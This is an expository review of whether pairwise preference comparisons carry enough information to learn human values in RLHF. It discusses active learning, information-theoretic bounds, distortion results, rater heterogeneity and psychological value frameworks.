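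Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report a smaller reduction in the data needed. They drew answers from 30 different models, had a large language model judge the selected pairs, and got equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data that fixed selection rules needed. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found essentially no reduction. They tested one selection method on models with up to 7 billion parameters, again with AI judges. It did no better than choosing pairs at random, and it made each round of training about 20 times slower. They suggest that pretraining has already taught these models so much that almost any pair of their answers is good enough for preference training.

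The methods differ in ways that may explain some of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues' method picks prompts on which the model is uncertain, but then takes the pairs with the largest predicted gap between the two answers. The learner can already predict most of those choices, so it should learn little from the labels, and the result is weak evidence against choosing pairs for how informative they are. Melikidze and colleagues designed their two new methods to favour large gaps because earlier work found that such pairs are useful for training an assistant. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) recommend almost the opposite.

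Zhao and Jun want the learner to order every pair correctly. Suppose it estimates that the gap in one pair lies between 1 and 5, and in another between −0.5 and 0.5. Older methods would ask about the first pair because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun would ask about the second, because the first range is entirely above zero and the order of that pair is already settled. On existing preference datasets, their methods needed fewer labels than earlier ones to reach the same accuracy. But mistakes matter least when the two options are close in value, so the best question depends on whether the developer wants a complete ranking or an assistant that avoids bad answers.

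### Predicting choices without knowing the weights

Ge and colleagues treat predicting people's choices and learning their weights as separate goals, and prove that a learner can fully achieve the first without the second. If raters make no mistakes, a learner can predict all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of further choices from the same source after a number of random comparisons that grows only as $d/\varepsilon$, whatever kinds of pairs the source supplies. There is no such guarantee for the weights. Suppose more of every attribute is good, and one option in each pair has more of all of them. Everyone prefers that option, so the learner predicts every choice correctly but learns nothing about how people trade one attribute against another, however many comparisons it sees.

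Noisy raters can help a learner because, under the Bradley-Terry model, how often people choose the better option reveals the size of their preference as well as its direction. Without noise, a learner can know the complete order of three outcomes and still not know whether the middle one is better than a coin toss between the best and the worst. Wang and colleagues prove that noise-free comparisons can leave the best course of action undetermined for this kind of reason. However, noise helps only to the extent that real choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and they may not.

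Noise doesn't help when two attributes always change together. Suppose that in every pair, the answer with one more unit of detail is also one unit longer. The difference between the two answers' scores is then the sum of the weights on detail and length, and the data contain no information about either weight separately. The table shows three people whose weights add up to 2, so they would choose with the same probabilities on every such pair. The last two columns give their scores for two answers of a kind the data never contained, one with 4 units of detail and 1 of length, the other with 1 unit of detail and 4 of length.

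| Weight on detail | Weight on length | Gap in every recorded pair | Score of short, detailed answer | Score of long, thin answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 11 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 11 |

The first person wants detail and dislikes length, and the third has the opposite preferences. A learner that confuses the two has no error by Zhu and colleagues' measure, because that measure averages over recorded pairs. If the attributes almost always move together, with a correlation of 0.99, the learner can eventually separate the weights, but it needs about 100 times as many comparisons as it would if the attributes varied independently.

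An active learner could ask people to compare a short, detailed answer with a long one with little detail. To do so, it has to treat detail and length as separate attributes and be able to produce answers that have one without the other. Ge and colleagues assume the learner can do both, since their method starts from a known list of attributes and can construct an option with any combination of them.

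## Are there proofs that comparisons alone cannot be enough?

If detail and length always change together, more comparisons of the same kind will never separate them. Several papers prove more general results of this sort, and some researchers conclude from them that comparisons can't be enough to learn what people value. Most of the proofs are sound, but few depend on how little information one comparison carries. Some hold even if raters answer every question without error, and one holds even if each answer is an exact number.

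### A minimum error from limited feedback

The result closest to the one-bit argument is in *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), which treats a rater as a communication channel with two steps. The rater forms a judgment $H$ from her values $U$, meaning what she truly wants, and then produces feedback $Y$ from that judgment, such as a click on one of two answers. All of this happens in a context $S$, such as the prompt. The learner sees $S$ and $Y$ but not $U$ or $H$, and it chooses an action. The action's loss, between 0 and 1, depends on how badly it fits $U$.

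Each step can lose information. People don't bring everything they care about to mind when they judge an answer, and a click can't express everything they think about it. Cao defines the capacity of a step as the most mutual information it can carry. The two steps together can't carry more than the one with the lower capacity, so the total capacity $C$ is the smaller of the two, averaged over contexts. For a click, $C$ is at most one bit.

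Now suppose that $M$ different targets are equally likely, and that each has its own best action. The best action for the real target costs at most $\varepsilon$, and an action that suits some other target costs at least $\varepsilon+\Delta$. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often anyone can pick the right one of $M$ possibilities from limited information about it. With information measured in bits, it gives

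$$R \ \ge\ (\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}\right),$$

where $R$ is the learner's average loss. If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is simply zero.

For example, suppose there are $2^{20}$ candidate targets, about a million, and the learner gets one click. Let the right action have a loss of 0 and every other action a loss of 1, so that $\varepsilon$ is 0 and $\Delta$ is 1. With $C=1$ and $\log_2 M=20$, the average loss is at least $1-2/20$, or 90% of the maximum. The true minimum is higher, because one click can at best halve the number of candidates, and the learner must then guess among about half a million.

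The formula doesn't include the number of labels. Cao concludes that, if the complexity of people's values and the capacity of the channel are fixed, "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". If that were true of ordinary preference data, it would be a very strong form of the one-bit argument, because a larger dataset would not help.

However, the formula leaves out the number of labels because it describes a learner that acts on a single piece of feedback. When Cao considers a dataset, each label has its own newly drawn target, so earlier labels carry no information about the current target. Similarly, if the opponent in the number-guessing game picked a new number after every question, three questions would no longer be enough to find the number, and asking more would not help.

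If the target stays fixed and each label adds a new bit, $m$ labels can carry $m$ bits, so $m$ replaces $C$ in the formula. The table shows the resulting bound for the example and the lowest error rate any learner could achieve.

| Labels about the same target | Fano bound on the error rate | Lowest achievable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.9998% |
| 10 | 45% | 99.9% |
| 17 | 10% | 87.5% |
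| 19 | 0% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

The bound falls to zero after 19 labels, and the 20th identifies the target. If each label carried 0.20 to 0.36 bits, as agreement rates suggest, the bound would fall to zero after 53 to 95 labels, provided their information didn't overlap.

Cao's bound applies to an assistant that must act after a single click from a stranger. More labels can't restore what raters never noticed, such as broken web addresses, but ratings or written comments from the same people would lack that information too, because it is lost when they form their judgments, before they click. The one-bit argument holds only if there is a limit on what many labels can reveal about the same stable values, and Cao's theorem doesn't prove one.

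When the target stays fixed, Fano's inequality gives a minimum number of comparisons rather than a minimum error that remains however many comparisons are collected. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it this way, with each comparison providing at most one bit of information.

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a very different model. Two agents observe the same environment, but one has less memory and therefore cannot distinguish some histories that the other can. In one test environment, an agent with 16 memory states distinguishes 781 classes of history, while an agent with a single state distinguishes 289. If all classes are equally common, the 16-state agent has to send the single-state agent $\log_2(781/289)$, or about 1.43 bits per step, to convey its intentions. Below this critical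 rate, the single-state agent will misunderstand some of them no matter how the two encode their messages.

Nixon then applies the idea to people and AI systems, measuring the capacity gap as the difference between the logarithms of the numbers of classes that each can distinguish. If a comparison with a strength mark carries up to two bits, the number of comparisons needed is at least half the gap, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the accuracy. A gap ten times as large would therefore need roughly ten times as many comparisons, a requirement that more data can meet.

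Nixon calls this a prediction about scaling and not a computable bound, because nobody knows how many classes a language model or a person distinguishes. The application to RLHF is also loose because the theorem covers messages from the agent with more capacity to the agent with less, so from the AI system to the person, whereas preference comparisons go from the person to the AI system. The count of classes also includes distinctions that rarely come up or make no difference to anyone's values. In the test environment, accounting for how often each class occurred reduced the estimated rate from 1.43 bits per step to 0.29 when the agent acted at random, and to 0.08 when it acted in a more structured way.

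### Order without magnitude

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that leaving out the strength of people's preferences can lead to significantly worse results, even with unlimited comparisons that are always correct.

One proof assumes that a language model is a set of strategies learned in pretraining, and that later training only changes which strategy the model uses for which prompts. The model can't recognise every prompt in advance, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them. The developer wants the choice of strategies with the highest average value. The proof also assumes that, for every prompt, raters correctly rank all the answers the strategies would give.

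A small example shows why the order may not be enough. Suppose a model can answer maths problems directly or carefully, but can't predict which of three problems is the hard one. The table gives the value of each answer to two users.

| User and strategy | Easy problem 1 | Easy problem 2 | Hard problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user, direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| First user, careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
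| Second user, direct | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Second user, careful | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first user is slightly annoyed by long answers to easy problems, but a wrong answer to the hard one is worthless to her. The second user has no patience for long answers to easy problems and can fix most mistakes himself. Both prefer the direct answer to each easy problem and the careful answer to the hard one, so every comparison has the same result for both. Yet the careful strategy is better for the first user and the direct one is better for the second. A learner could not tell from these comparisons which user it was serving, however many it saw.

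The general theorem covers every pretrained model and every method of training on comparisons. For each combination, there are some values for which the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, the factor is on the order of ten. The proof uses ideas from the study of elections, treating prompts as voters and strategies as candidates. In that field, distortion is the ratio between the best possible outcome and the outcome that a voting rule guarantees.

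*Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) lists the known limits for rules that use only rankings. With $m$ candidates, the best possible distortion is on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ for rules that may choose partly at random and $m^2$ for rules that may not. But if how much each voter dislikes a candidate behaves like a distance between them, some rules guarantee a result within a factor of 3 of the best, however many candidates there are. Rankings omit the strength of preferences in both settings, so the difference comes from the assumed structure of those preferences.

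Structure also matters for language models. Zhao and colleagues allow the values of answers to one prompt to be unrelated to the values of answers to another. If values are instead a weighted sum of known attributes, a learner can use other pairs to find out how much length a user will tolerate for correctness, which makes the two users in the table easy to tell apart. The problem also disappears if the model can recognise hard problems in advance, because it can then use the better strategy for each problem. One more comparison would also be enough if each user could choose between the two complete sets of three answers, but the theorem only allows comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

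Under the Bradley-Terry model, the noise in people's choices reveals how much more they value one answer than another. Zhao and colleagues accept this for the usual formula but doubt that real inconsistency measures strength of preference so neatly. They also prove a similar limit for a variant in which people prefer an answer worth $u$ to one worth $v$ with probability $u/(u+v)$. Answers worth 0.9 and 0.3 then produce a 75% preference, and so do answers worth 0.09 and 0.03, although the difference in value is ten times as large in the first pair. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model would fit these choices perfectly, with the logarithm of an answer's value as its score, so a developer couldn't tell from the good fit that the scores were the wrong thing to average.

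Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in practice. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, they selected two correct answers, one in which the model had backtracked and one in which it hadn't. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, compared them and preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This fits the easy problems in the table, where careful work is unnecessary. However, because both answers were always correct, the test left out cases in which backtracking prevents a wrong answer. It shows that comparisons can discourage a useful habit, but not how much they would discourage it across a mixed set of questions.

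The theorem supports step 4 of the one-bit argument, the claim that quite different values can fit the same choices. It doesn't need steps 1 to 3, because it holds even with unlimited comparisons. It also suggests a remedy, which is to add a few numerical judgments. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that uses such judgments to keep distortion below a constant, and the number required grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

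### Many people with a few answers each

Pooling choices from different people can also hide how strongly they feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two answers. Everyone values the first at 0.5, while 90% of people value the second at 1 and the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. The first answer has the higher average value, 0.5 against −0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, people choose the second about 56% of the time, so a reward model trained on the pooled choices would score it higher. This happens because each choice counts equally, whether the person is deeply offended or has only a mild preference.

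Recording who gave each answer helps, but each person may still have to give many answers. In *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) assume, like Jamieson and Nowak, that people prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal point, but their learner doesn't know how to measure closeness. If the options are cups of tea that vary in sweetness and strength, it has to find out how much a step in sweetness matters compared with a step in strength, and whether the two interact. Everyone shares this measure of distance, called a metric, but each person has their own ideal tea. A metric of this kind on $d$ attributes takes $d(d+1)/2$ numbers to specify, which is 3 for the tea and 500,500 for a thousand attributes.

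Wang, So and Vinayak prove that if each person answers $d$ comparisons or fewer, the answers reveal nothing about the metric. This holds even with infinitely many people, and even if each person reports exactly how much closer one option is than the other. The proof requires only that the options aren't specially arranged, which is true of almost every finite set of options.

We can see why by writing out one answer. Let a person with ideal point $u$ compare options $x$ and $y$, and let the matrix $M$ represent the metric. The difference between her squared distances to the two options is

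$$x^\top M x - y^\top M y + (x-y)^\top v, \qquad v=-2Mu.$$

Here $M$ is the same for everyone, while $v$ is a list of $d$ unknown numbers specific to her. If we assume any metric, even a wildly wrong one, the first two terms are known, so $d$ answers give $d$ equations for the $d$ unknowns in $v$, and these equations have a solution. A wrong metric can therefore still fit her answers, because $v$ can compensate for the error. The same is true of the next person, who has $d$ unknowns of her own.

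With a thousand attributes, a million people could each give exact numerical answers to a thousand questions without ruling out a single metric, because all the information in those billion numbers could be about individual tastes. If each person instead answered 1,001 suitably chosen questions, exact answers from 500,500 people would be enough to determine the whole metric. The total number of bits in a dataset can therefore be a poor guide to what can be learned from it.

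In this theorem, "nothing" means that every metric remains possible. The theorem makes no assumptions about where people's ideal points are. A learner that already knew something about how ideal points are distributed could judge some metrics more probable than others, because a wrong metric might fit the answers only if people had very strange ideal points.

The result also depends on how the options are arranged. Suppose some of the teas differ only in sweetness, so that they lie on a line. Exact answers to two comparisons among three of these teas determine both how much sweetness matters and which point on the line the person likes best. Other people can compare teas that differ only in strength, or teas that get sweeter and stronger together, and the learner can combine the three results into the full metric. In general, if options fall into groups that vary in only $r$ ways, $r+1$ answers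 per person can be enough, as long as there are enough people and enough groups. In simulations by Wang, So and Vinayak with ten attributes, 80 lines of options and noisy yes-or-no answers, two answers per person gave good estimates of the metric. A developer would have to find such groups in its data, and with a thousand attributes it would need at least 500,500 different lines.

### What a second answer reveals

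Whether one answer per person is enough depends on what the developer wants to know. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's values are a weighted sum of known attributes, and that the developer can construct a pair of options that differ in any direction. One comparison per person is then enough to find the average weights, and therefore the option with the highest average value.

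The method asks different people about random directions. It multiplies each direction by the share of people who prefer the option on that side, then averages the results. By symmetry, everything cancels except the part along the average weights. The number of people needed depends on the number of attributes and the accuracy required, but doesn't grow with the size of the population.

This is consistent with the example of the offended minority because Ge, Halpern and colleagues assume that every person's list of weights has the same overall length, so nobody can care ten times as much as anyone else. That assumption supplies some of the information about magnitude that comparisons leave out, and it is hard to check from people's choices.

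One comparison per person can't reveal how people differ. Suppose half of one population wants formal letters, the other half wants casual ones, and nobody cares about humour. In a second population, half want funny letters, half want serious ones, and nobody cares about formality. If people who have no preference choose at random, every question splits both populations evenly. A developer couldn't tell whether formality or humour divided people, so it wouldn't know which kind of letter would upset half of them.

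Asking each person a second question solves this. Suppose everyone chooses between a formal, funny letter and a casual, serious one, and then between a formal, serious letter and a casual, funny one. People in the first population will pick the formal letter both times or the casual letter both times. People in the second will pick one of each. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to determine the entire distribution of weights in the population. A single question can do the same if it asks whether one option is better than the other by more than a fixed amount. But they note that preference datasets typically don't record which rater gave each answer, and without that record a second answer from the same person is no more useful than an answer from someone else.

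Offering a third option can have a similar effect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who found that choices between two options are sometimes not enough to separate hidden groups with different preferences, and recommend three-way feedback instead. For example, suppose that half of a restaurant's customers like mild curry best, then medium, then hot, and the other half have the reverse order. At a second restaurant, half like medium best, then mild, then hot, and the other half like hot best, then mild, then medium. At both restaurants, every two-way choice splits the customers evenly. But if customers choose among all three, nobody at the first restaurant picks medium, while half of the customers at the second do.

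A choice among three options can carry up to 1.58 bits, not much more than the one bit a two-way choice can carry. The three-way choice solves the problem here mainly because it links preferences within the same person, which two-way choices from separate people never do, however many are collected.

### Conflicts within one person

An even split may also come from people who are undecided. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when data can distinguish lasting differences between people from forced choices that hide another response, such as a tie. The same difficulty can arise with a single person, because her priorities may conflict.

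Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study how someone might want an automated decision rule to behave. Suppose a woman wants a rule for allocating donated kidneys to give patients from two towns equal shares overall. If we show her two equally ill patients, one from each town, she has no reason to choose either, because the right choice depends on who received the other kidneys. Her answers will look like those of someone who doesn't care about the towns. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of individual cases can't detect the strongest priorities of this kind, even if the learner knows they might exist.

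A comparison of complete rules could detect this one. If one rule splits the kidneys evenly and the other gives them all to one town, her choice between them reveals what thousands of individual cases couldn't, even though it is still a one-bit answer. Such comparisons are hard to make in practice, because a person can look at two patients or two poems much more easily than at everything a rule will ever do. For a language model, a person would have to compare how two versions behave across all of their conversations.

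Other priorities apply to individual cases but conflict with each other. In two of Flanigan and Si's examples, a person must choose between saving her mother and saving a thousand strangers, and between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. She might answer both questions inconsistently. The Bradley-Terry model would then give the two options in each pair similar scores and could not record that the first choice was agonising and the second trivial.

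Flanigan and Si tested the effect of letting people report that they can't decide. They simulated people with priorities about known attributes, and the learner chose its questions based on earlier answers. It needed considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision, even when a single "undecided" option covered both conflict and indifference. With three possible responses, an answer can carry more than one bit, and "undecided" is useful because it shows that the case is close to the point where the person's preference would change. Real people may use the option less consistently, for example to avoid an unpleasant question.

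### Would global values need ten million samples?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a broader claim, which they call the alignment trilemma. They argue that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values, stay reliable under attack or changed conditions, and remain practical to train. They estimate that representing the world's population would take $10^7$ to $10^8$ samples, while current practice uses $10^3$ to $10^4$.

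The second figure is too low if it refers to comparisons, because Bai and colleagues had already collected about 162,000 in 2022. It is more plausible as a count of people. Sahoo and colleagues use similar numbers for both, with $10^3$ to $10^4$ preference pairs in one place and about $10^3$ annotators in another. Sahoo and colleagues' figures imply a shortfall of a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, but with 162,000 comparisons it would be a factor of about 60 to 600.

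The larger figure is harder to justify. Sahoo and colleagues count a system as representative if its estimate of the average value people place on its behaviour is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average, and they want $\varepsilon$ to be below 0.01. If people chosen at random rated one system's behaviour from 0 to 1, about 18,000 ratings, rather than millions, would put the estimate within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population was one million or eight billion. Training takes more data because it requires estimates for many possible systems, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues' result shows that the amount needn't grow with the population.

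The definition also misses much of what people usually mean by representation. A system could estimate the average perfectly while a tenth of the population found its behaviour intolerable. The choice of respondents also matters, as well as the number of comparisons, because a hundred million comparisons from a single city could still give the wrong average for the world.

Sahoo and colleagues give a different requirement for a system that is both representative and robust. The number of samples must grow in proportion to the population times the number of conditions the system must withstand, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. With eight billion people, one condition and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, this comes to $8\times10^{13}$ samples, or 800,000 times the top of their range. The exponential bound at the centre of the trilemma doesn't produce the figure of ten million either, because it counts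 computing operations, not human judgments.

The counting argument from the previous section does give a number in that range if there are a million known attributes that simply add up. Finding their weights to within about six degrees would then take at least 9 to 17 million labels. Sahoo and colleagues use a million value dimensions as their example for all cultural preferences, and suggest that developers could instead focus on about 30 values concerned with human rights. By the same calculation, those 30 would take at least 270 to 480 labels.

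## How many dimensions do human values have?

Psychologists usually describe human values with two to 19 dimensions, while a study of conversations with an AI assistant listed a few thousand values. The numbers differ mainly because the researchers counted different things, some of which have little effect on how many comparisons an AI system needs to learn from.

### Psychologists' lists

In the 1970s, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach asked people to rank 36 values. Half were goals in life, such as happiness and inner harmony, and half were ways of behaving. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* describes how the psychologists Schwartz and Bilsky used his survey as the starting point for a new theory. Their theory became the most commonly used model of values in the studies that *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reviewed.

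Schwartz's original list has ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. They form a circle in which neighbours such as power and achievement tend to matter to the same people, while actions that serve one value often conflict with the values on the opposite side.

The theory does not require exactly ten values. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014), which Schwartz co-wrote, explains that researchers can divide the circle into any number of values, depending on their purpose. A newer version has 19, splitting universalism, for example, into concern for all people, protection of nature, and tolerance. Researchers can also combine the 19 into four groups on two axes, as *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in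 Southwest China* explains. One axis contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts self-enhancement with self-transcendence.

How many values researchers can tell apart also depends on how many questions they ask. According to Cieciuch and colleagues, researchers using a 21-question survey could separate only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring values on the circle. With a 57-question version, researchers distinguished all 19 in a sample of about 3,000 people from eight countries.

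Other lists are shorter. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed to explain moral judgments, began with five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It leaves out values that aren't mainly moral, such as pleasure and achievement. A still broader scheme has only two dimensions, agency (getting ahead) and communion (getting along). In *Pursuit of communal values in an agentic manner* (Abele, 2014), people rated ten agentic values, such as status and ambition, and ten communal values, such as loyalty and compassion, from 1 to 7. Among 201 people in Germany, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.05, so how much someone cared about one set barely predicted how much they cared about the other.

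### What factor analysis leaves out

Psychologists often use factor analysis to find or check such groupings. It starts from many people's ratings of many values and looks for ratings that rise and fall together from person to person. If people who care more than average about ambition also care more than average about status, a single factor may account for both. In the usual model, person $i$'s rating of value $j$ is

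$$x_{ij} = m_j + l_{j1}z_{i1} + \dots + l_{jk}z_{ik} + \text{noise}.$$

$m_j$ is the average rating of value $j$, the $z$ terms are the person's scores on $k$ factors, and the $l$ terms show how strongly each factor affects that value. Researchers try different numbers of factors and usually stop when another one would explain little more. This doesn't always produce a single answer. *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (Abele, Hauke and colleagues, 2016) splits agency into competence and assertiveness, and communion into warmth and morality. Both the two-factor and the four-factor model fitted data from 1,808 people well.

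The factors describe only how people differ from the average. The table shows invented ratings from four people.

| Person | Honesty | Compassion | Ambition | Status | Not being poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Two factors account for every difference between these people. One raises honesty and compassion together, and the other raises ambition and status together. Not being poisoned has the highest average rating, but everyone rates it the same, so it correlates with nothing and has no effect on the factors. A learner that knew only the factor scores wouldn't know how much these people value not being poisoned, or that they care more about honesty than ambition on average, because that information is in the $m_j$ terms.

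The averages also differ in real samples. In Abele's German sample, communal values averaged 5.8 and agentic values 4.3. In a Russian sample of 328 people, the averages were 5.7 and 4.7. An assistant that gave the two kinds of values equal weight would be wrong about the typical person in both samples, but the correlations used in factor analysis don't show this difference in averages.

Psychologists' counts therefore indicate how much information it takes to tell people apart. If we round a person's scores on Schwartz's 19 values to six levels each, recording them all takes at most 49 bits. At 0.20 to 0.36 bits per label, collecting 49 bits would take 140 to 250 labels. But that would be enough only if the AI system had already learned what nearly everyone values and what "benevolence" or "tradition" requires in a particular case.

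### Thousands of named values

For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied conversations instead of using a questionnaire. They sampled 700,000 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. They then used a language model to label the values in each conversation, with one to four words per value. This produced 3,307 different values for Claude's answers and 2,483 for users' messages.

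Neither figure counts what people value. The larger one describes Claude and includes any consideration that seemed to guide an answer, even if Claude never mentioned it. For users, the model counted only explicitly stated values, partly to protect their privacy, and found none in 55% of the conversations.

The researchers then used software to sort Claude's 3,307 values into 266 groups, those into 26 larger groups, and those into five: practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge), social, protective and personal. They chose the number of levels and the final number of groups in advance, so the five groups are a convenient way to organise the list but provide no evidence that values have five dimensions.

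The total of 3,307 depends on the method as well. Many labels overlap, and the ten most common user values include both "clarity" and "clear communication", and both "accuracy" and "precision". If nearly everyone who wants one value in such a pair also wants the other, giving them separate weights adds little. Three quarters of Claude's values appeared less than 0.04% of the time, so a larger sample would presumably have produced more labels, especially as the privacy rules removed any that came from only one or a few conversations.

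On the other hand, one word can cover several considerations. Huang and colleagues found separate labels for the autonomy of patients, learners and teams. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that one-word values such as "freedom" aren't very informative, and propose defining values as the criteria people use to make choices. If a Christian girl asks a chatbot whether to have an abortion, "freedom" could mean encouraging her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, or helping her find actions that affirm her autonomy. An answer could do one without the other, so under this definition "freedom" can be two values instead of one.

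Even if all 3,307 names stood for known attributes with independent weights that add up, finding those weights to within about six degrees would take about 11,000 bits. That is at least 31,000 to 55,000 labels, well under the number in Bai and colleagues' dataset. A long list of values therefore doesn't support the one-bit argument by itself.

This calculation also assumes that there are correct weights to find. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, rejects that assumption, citing the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often can't be measured on a common scale. A system could avoid weights by keeping a separate score for each value and leaving some options unranked, but, as Spizzirri points out, it would still have to choose one option when it acted. If Berlin was right, comparisons could show which trade-offs people made, but those trade-offs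 might not follow from any set of weights.

### Is there a short description of human values?

The best-known argument that values are complex is about description length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in essays from 2007 to 2009 that no short rule captures what people want. In one example, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building has a machine that grants wishes literally. If the wish is only to get her far away from the building, the machine may do it with an explosion. Adding that she must survive still allows a terrible injury, and each further correction exposes something else that the wisher cared about but hadn't mentioned. In another essay, he wrote that a future preserving nearly everything people value except their dislike of boredom might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever.

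This became known as the complexity-of-value thesis. The examples are good evidence that very short rules can't capture human values, but they don't show how many bits are needed. They also assume a listener with almost no prior knowledge, whereas a firefighter would understand the first wish without any corrections.

A common reply is that the genome limits how complex human values can be. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, each carrying at most two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The innate part of human values has to fit within that limit, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. A commenter on *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* summarises a stronger version, in which the innate sources of values are no more complex than tens or hundreds of crude face detectors, and asks whether this contradicts the complexity-of-value thesis.

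The two claims are compatible, because a hundred crude detectors might take up a tiny part of the genome and still be far harder to describe than "maximise happiness". The full limit of six billion bits is too high to settle much about comparisons, because it is nearly 200,000 times the 32,000 bits we estimated Bai and colleagues' dataset could supply at most.

People also learn values from experience and from their culture. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language, and that simpler reward signals help connect these concepts to behaviour. The essay warns that much of this is speculation well ahead of the science. If it is broadly right, the genome limits only part of the total. Writing $K$ for description length, we have

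$$K(V) \ \le\ K(G) + K(E) + c,$$

where $V$ is a person's values, $G$ is her genome, $E$ is everything she has experienced, and $c$ is a constant for the rules by which genes and experience shape a brain. Her values don't depend on every detail of her life, so $K(V)$ is probably far below this sum. But the size of the genome gives no limit on what she learned. For an AI system, the learned part may be easier to get than the innate part, because people have written so much of their culture down, and a base model learns from that writing in pretraining.

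### The low-dimensional bottleneck

In January 2026, Gunnar Zarncke argued in the forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* that an AI system can learn human values only because evolution made them simple. Drawing on a model of the brain by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Zarncke proposes that motivation passes through a few channels that each carry little information. A small genetic change could then adjust one kind of behaviour without disturbing the rest. This compression would lose some detail and sometimes make a person's choices inconsistent. Zarncke therefore treats inconsistency, which others see as an obstacle to learning values, as a possible sign that those values are simple enough to learn.

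The post supports this with a calculation based on a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner watches an expert perform a task, such as driving, and assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it will do as well as the expert to within $\varepsilon$ if the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfies

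$$m \ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. A value of 0.9 means looking about 10 steps ahead, and 0.99 means about 100. With the post's values of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations.

| Features | About 10 steps ahead | About 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
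| 10 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| 1,000 | 210 million | 21 billion |

Abbeel and Ng prove that 20 billion demonstrations are sufficient, which leaves open whether a few hundred would also be enough. Zarncke writes that "we are doomed" if complex values take at least 20 billion samples to learn, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

The largest figure also depends on a very strict accuracy requirement. The theorem measures $\varepsilon$ as a shortfall in total reward, which has a maximum of $1/(1-\gamma)$. When the learner looks about 100 steps ahead, that maximum is 100, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is a tolerance of 0.1%, not the 10% the post describes. If we allow a shortfall of 10% of the maximum, the formula gives about 2.1 million demonstrations for 1,000 features and about 12,000 for 10, whatever the horizon.

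A later theorem, in Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, keeps the number of features, $k$, inside the logarithm but removes it as a multiplier. When the number of features goes from 10 to 1,000, the number of demonstrations sufficient for the guarantee grows by 77%, whereas the older formula multiplied it by 177. Syed and Schapire believe the improvement also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which would mean the penalty for having many features came largely from the older proof.

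Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer demonstrations than the formula calls for. One used a simulated grid with 64 features and a $\gamma$ of 0.99, for which the formula, with the post's settings, would require about a billion demonstrations. The learner approached the expert's performance after only a few, though the experiment didn't require the same accuracy as the formula. In a driving simulator with 15 features, the algorithm imitated each of five driving styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, after a single two-minute demonstration.

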